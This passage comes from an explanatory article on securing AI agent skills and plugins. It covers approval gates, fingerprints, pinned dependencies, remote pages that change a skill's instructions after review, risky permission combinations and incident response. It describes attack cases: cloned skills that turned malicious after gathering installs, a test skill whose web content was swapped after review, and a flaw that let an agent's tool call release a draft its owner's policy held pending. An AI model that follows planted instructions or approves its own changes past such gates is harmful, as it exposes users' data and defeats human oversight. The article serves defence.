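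The skill is therefore off while it waits for review, which is the safer default. But a commit covers the whole repository. If travel-expenses shares a repository with 39 other skills, correcting a typo in any of them switches off all 40, and the reviewer will be tempted to trust them all again without looking. The check would probably also miss an agent's edits to its own copy of a skill, because changing a file on disk doesn't alter the commit until somebody records the change in Git.

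Hermes Agent is more lenient with skills that come with a code repository, because its repeat scans hold back only those judged dangerous. If travel-expenses lived in a trusted repository, version 1.3 would arrive with the next routine update. Uploading receipts is an ordinary web request, so the scanner might well not flag it as dangerous, in which case nobody would have to approve the new version. Nous Research also lets scheduled jobs run skills from a repository the user has already trusted, so version 1.3 could run unattended that same night.

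| Change to travel-expenses | Palo Alto Networks | Moltis | Hermes Agent, repository skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.3 uploads receipts | Needs a new decision | Off until someone trusts it again | New scan, and stays on unless the verdict is dangerous |
| New release of the currency library | Approval stands | Trust stands, though installing a dependency needs its own confirmation | No new scan |
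| Rewritten allowances page | Approval stands | Trust stands | No new scan |

### When the check can be bypassed

A fingerprint protects users only if the agent program compares it with the files it received. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the security firm AIR disclosed in September 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could all install plugin code other than the reviewed version that a marketplace had specified. The agent program should therefore check the files after downloading them. The marketplace can't do this check because the mismatch arises on the user's machine.

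AIR sells a competing marketplace, so it benefits from alarm about the flaw. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released fixes, which is good evidence that the flaw was real. Microsoft had not fixed Copilot when Help Net Security published its report, and Google told users of Gemini CLI to move to a newer product. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* also reports GitHub's reply that its hosting service already prevents the problem. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

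A gate can also fail because it relies on unverified input from the agent. GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026) lists an OpenClaw advisory, dated 2 July, for a flaw through which an agent's tool call could apply a Skill Workshop draft even though the owner's policy required the draft to stay pending. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity (5.3 out of 10) and classes it as relying on untrusted input for a security decision. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.6.

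This is the problem of a requester releasing its own draft, except that here the owner had chosen the right setting. The gate should read the approval from a record that the agent can't write, and ignore any claim of approval in the agent's request. Makers can easily test this by having an agent try to apply a pending draft and confirming that the attempt fails.

### Approving an update

If every update needs a new approval, the reviewer's work grows with the number of skills and how often they change. A company with 40 approved skills, each updated once a month, has about two updates to review per working day. That is manageable if the reviewer reads only the changes. When a member of an organisation submits an update to a skill or plugin, Anthropic shows the administrator the scan result, every file, and the changes since the published version. For travel-expenses, the list of changes would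 show the new upload step.

The person reviewing the change should also understand the work the skill is used for. Anthropic advises that when a company policy changes, the policy's owner should approve the matching change to the skill. A security engineer might find nothing wrong with the upload, since it does exactly what the instructions describe, but someone in finance would know whether the company has a contract with that archive service.

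Automatic updates remove this step. Help Net Security reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, although Anthropic leaves automatic updates off for marketplaces that companies host themselves. When these updates are on, the user has in effect approved the author and whatever the author publishes later. That can be reasonable for a large software company whose security fixes the user wants quickly, but it requires much more trust when the author's account is only a week old.

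Skills can also build a good reputation before they become harmful. In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reported that cloned skills on skills.sh began collecting installs on 5 July, while still clean, and turned malicious on 11 July. The installs and clean scans from before 11 July applied only to the earlier text. A marketplace should therefore show installs and scan results for each version, and a company's approval gate shouldn't count those of earlier versions in an update's favor.

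A fingerprint recorded on 5 July would not have matched on 11 July, so the check would have protected anyone who had already approved the clean copy. But someone who first installed the skill on 12 July would have recorded the malicious version's fingerprint, and every later check would have passed.

A skill's owner can change as well as its text. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that skill indexes still listed and that a stranger could have taken over. The repositories held 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. A change of ownership should therefore cancel an approval of the source, even if the address and files stay the same. A missing source is a weaker warning sign. The marketplaces' indexes listed 21,800 skills that were no longer in their original repositories, often just because somebody had reorganised the folders.

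### Packages that change under a fixed version

Pinning a skill to one version doesn't necessarily pin the packages its code uses. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server that the security company Corelight had set to run one exact release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the one that handles encryption. The packages that a skill's scripts use can change in the same way.

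The project came with a lock file, which lists every package with its exact version and fingerprint. The program that launched the server skipped this file and fetched packages from the public registry whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would fetch packages from a public registry in a similar way. The sample is small and Corelight picked it, so this proportion isn't an estimate for MCP servers in general.

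A skill's scripts have the same weakness. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* notes that the standard for listing dependencies in a Python script recommends fixed versions but doesn't require them, so travel-expenses follows the standard even though it doesn't fix the version of its currency library.

A lock file inside the skill's folder extends the approval to the packages. The skill's fingerprint covers the lock file, and the lock file holds a fingerprint for each package, so nobody can swap a package without causing a mismatch. This works only if the program installs from the lock file and rejects anything that doesn't match. Corelight set up five servers this way and started them 457 times in two weeks, and each server's list of packages stayed the same.

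Frozen packages miss security fixes, however. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched that day. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, checks nightly whether the servers he maintains have known vulnerabilities and updates any affected server the next morning. Few home users will do this, so automatic updates may be safer for them than a frozen version they forget to update.

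A middle course is to wait a few days before accepting a new release, except for urgent fixes. The attacker behind the cloned skills also published two malicious packages on PyPI, Python's main package registry, and according to Zenity Labs, other researchers spotted each within two hours. A one-day delay would have avoided both packages but done little against the skills, which stayed malicious for three weeks before anyone reported them.

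### Instructions fetched while the skill runs

Web pages are the largest gap in these defences. If SKILL.md includes an instruction to read a page and follow it, the page is part of the instructions, but it isn't in the folder, so the fingerprint doesn't cover it. A remote MCP server has the same weakness, because its operator can change what a tool does without touching the user's machine.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the firm AIR published a harmless test skill, then changed the web content it relied on after the skill had passed review. By AIR's own count, the test reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that number, and *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also gives it only as the firm's claim. Even if the true number is far smaller, reviewers have to check the pages a skill depends on and assume that those pages will change.

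Scanners can at least detect that a skill depends on the web. In skills.sh's *1k-new-skill* (2026) audit, Snyk gave a skill a warning and a medium risk rating because it requires the agent to fetch guidelines from two web pages during the task. Both pages are part of Anthropic's documentation, so the danger was probably small. But a scan can't show what any page will contain next month, and a gate that lets medium findings through would also let through a skill that fetches its guidelines from a stranger's website.

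The company could deal with the allowances page in several ways:

- **Copy the page into the skill's folder.** The fingerprint then covers it, and the skill no longer needs the web. Someone has to replace the copy when the allowances change, and that replacement goes through the gate like any other update.
- **Store a fingerprint of the page.** The program fetches the page each time and stops if it has changed. This suits a plain text file but not an ordinary web page, where a new date or advertisement would stop the skill every day. Some servers also send different pages to different visitors, so the reviewer should store what the agent's own connection receives.
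- **Extract only the data.** A script reads the page, accepts a country and an amount, and passes nothing else to the model. An attacker could still enter a false allowance, but couldn't give the agent new instructions.

Extracting the data is the best choice for travel-expenses because the skill needs only the page's changing numbers, not its prose. It doesn't help a skill that has to read unfamiliar pages, such as one for web research. The company can't approve that content in advance, so it has to limit what the agent can do after reading it, either with a sandbox or by requiring approval before the agent sends anything.

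### Skills that are safe only apart

Approving skills one at a time also does not show whether they are safe together. Twenty approved skills form 190 pairs, and each new skill adds a pair with every existing one, so nobody will review every pair.

The most serious combinations of skills involve their permissions, because a session can pool the permissions of every skill it loads, as SkillGuard's sessions appear to do. Suppose travel-expenses can read employees' bank details, a research skill reads web pages, and a third skill emails customers. A reviewer could reasonably approve each of them, but a session that loads all three can read private data, take in outside content and send data out. A gate can catch this without a review of every pair. Each time the session loads a skill, the gate can combine the permissions of all the loaded skills and prompt for a decision when they first include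 a dangerous combination.

Harmless instructions can clash too. If the travel-expenses skill rounds amounts to whole euros to keep the form readable, and a tax skill later treats those amounts as exact, the tax return will be wrong although neither skill is faulty. No check on powers would find this, but running the tasks that people combine, with all the relevant skills loaded, is more likely to.

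A skill that contains nothing harmful can still send the agent to one that does. Zenity Labs found that many of the cloned skills referred the agent to others in the same family. Red Hat (2026) describes a similar chain in plugins, where a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script and the script reaches an MCP server, although the user consented only to an install. A reviewer therefore has to follow these references to the end. If a skill refers to something outside the package, either the approval should name it or the gate should block the reference.

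In Hermes Agent, users can define a bundle, a short file that loads several named skills with one command. This could make combinations easier to review, because a team could test a bundle as a unit and approve it for a recurring job. But the file lists the skills by name or path, with no fingerprints, so an update to any of them changes what the bundle loads without changing the file the team approved.

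### After a bad approval

Reviewers will approve some bad skills, and the first step is then to stop the skill. Moltis has an emergency action that disables every installed third-party skill and plugin at once. This is crude, but it helps in the first hour, when the company may know that data is leaking but not which skill is responsible. The company can then turn the skills back on one at a time as it clears them.

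Disabling a skill may not stop everything it started. An agent that has already read the instructions can go on following them until its session ends, and a script or scheduled job may keep running. An emergency procedure should therefore end the agent's sessions and stop its background jobs. Skills that the agent wrote itself also need checking, because they may repeat steps it learned from the bad skill, and disabling third-party skills would miss them.

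Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't delete installed copies. Vercel and GitHub took down the cloned skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still had to delete theirs by hand. Zenity Labs warns that copied instructions may also remain in other repositories and catalogues. The displayed total of 1.7 million installs across the whole family isn't a count of people affected, since one user can account for many installs.

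A company can find identical copies of a skill, whatever their names, by searching its systems for the skill's fingerprint. This misses copies edited by even one character, so the company should also search for the skill's name and any distinctive web address in it. The search has to include shared folders, code repositories, and files such as AGENTS.md, where the skill may have left instructions.

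The company also has to find out what the skill did. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, argues that a marketplace isn't ready to distribute such add-ons at scale unless its records can answer four questions. A company could keep its own records on the same plan:

| Question | What to record for travel-expenses |
|---|---|
| What ran? | The fingerprint of the version used, and the time of each run |
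| What access did it have? | The folders, logins and tools open to the session, and the other skills loaded |
| What did it change? | The files it wrote, the addresses it contacted and what it sent |
| When did someone stop it? | The time of the order to disable it, and any activity after that |

Current products record parts of this. Hermes Agent stores each marketplace skill's source, fingerprint and scan findings, along with the scanner's version and the time. A reviewer can use these records to tell what the user installed and whether the scanner has been improved since the scan. Moltis logs when skills are installed, enabled or disabled, and when their trust status changes. Its log would show that travel-expenses was active on 25 March, but not which receipts it uploaded. Moltis keeps this log in the user's home folder, where an agent with a shell could probably edit it, so a company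 should send a copy to another machine.

Bouzoukas also wants marketplaces to notify affected users and publish how quickly they disable and remove malicious add-ons. Both would help, but removal speed doesn't include the time before anyone notices the problem. The cloned skills were malicious for 22 days, and the marketplace's response took at most half a day of that. An agent that used one of them twice a day would have run it about 44 times. Marketplaces could publish a more informative figure by counting from the day the harmful version appeared.

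Good records also limit the clean-up. Zenity Labs advises treating the agent and its machine as compromised if the malicious code ran, and replacing every credential the agent could have read if nobody can rule out that it ran. A company doesn't need to replace those credentials if its records show that it only ever ran the copy from 5 July.
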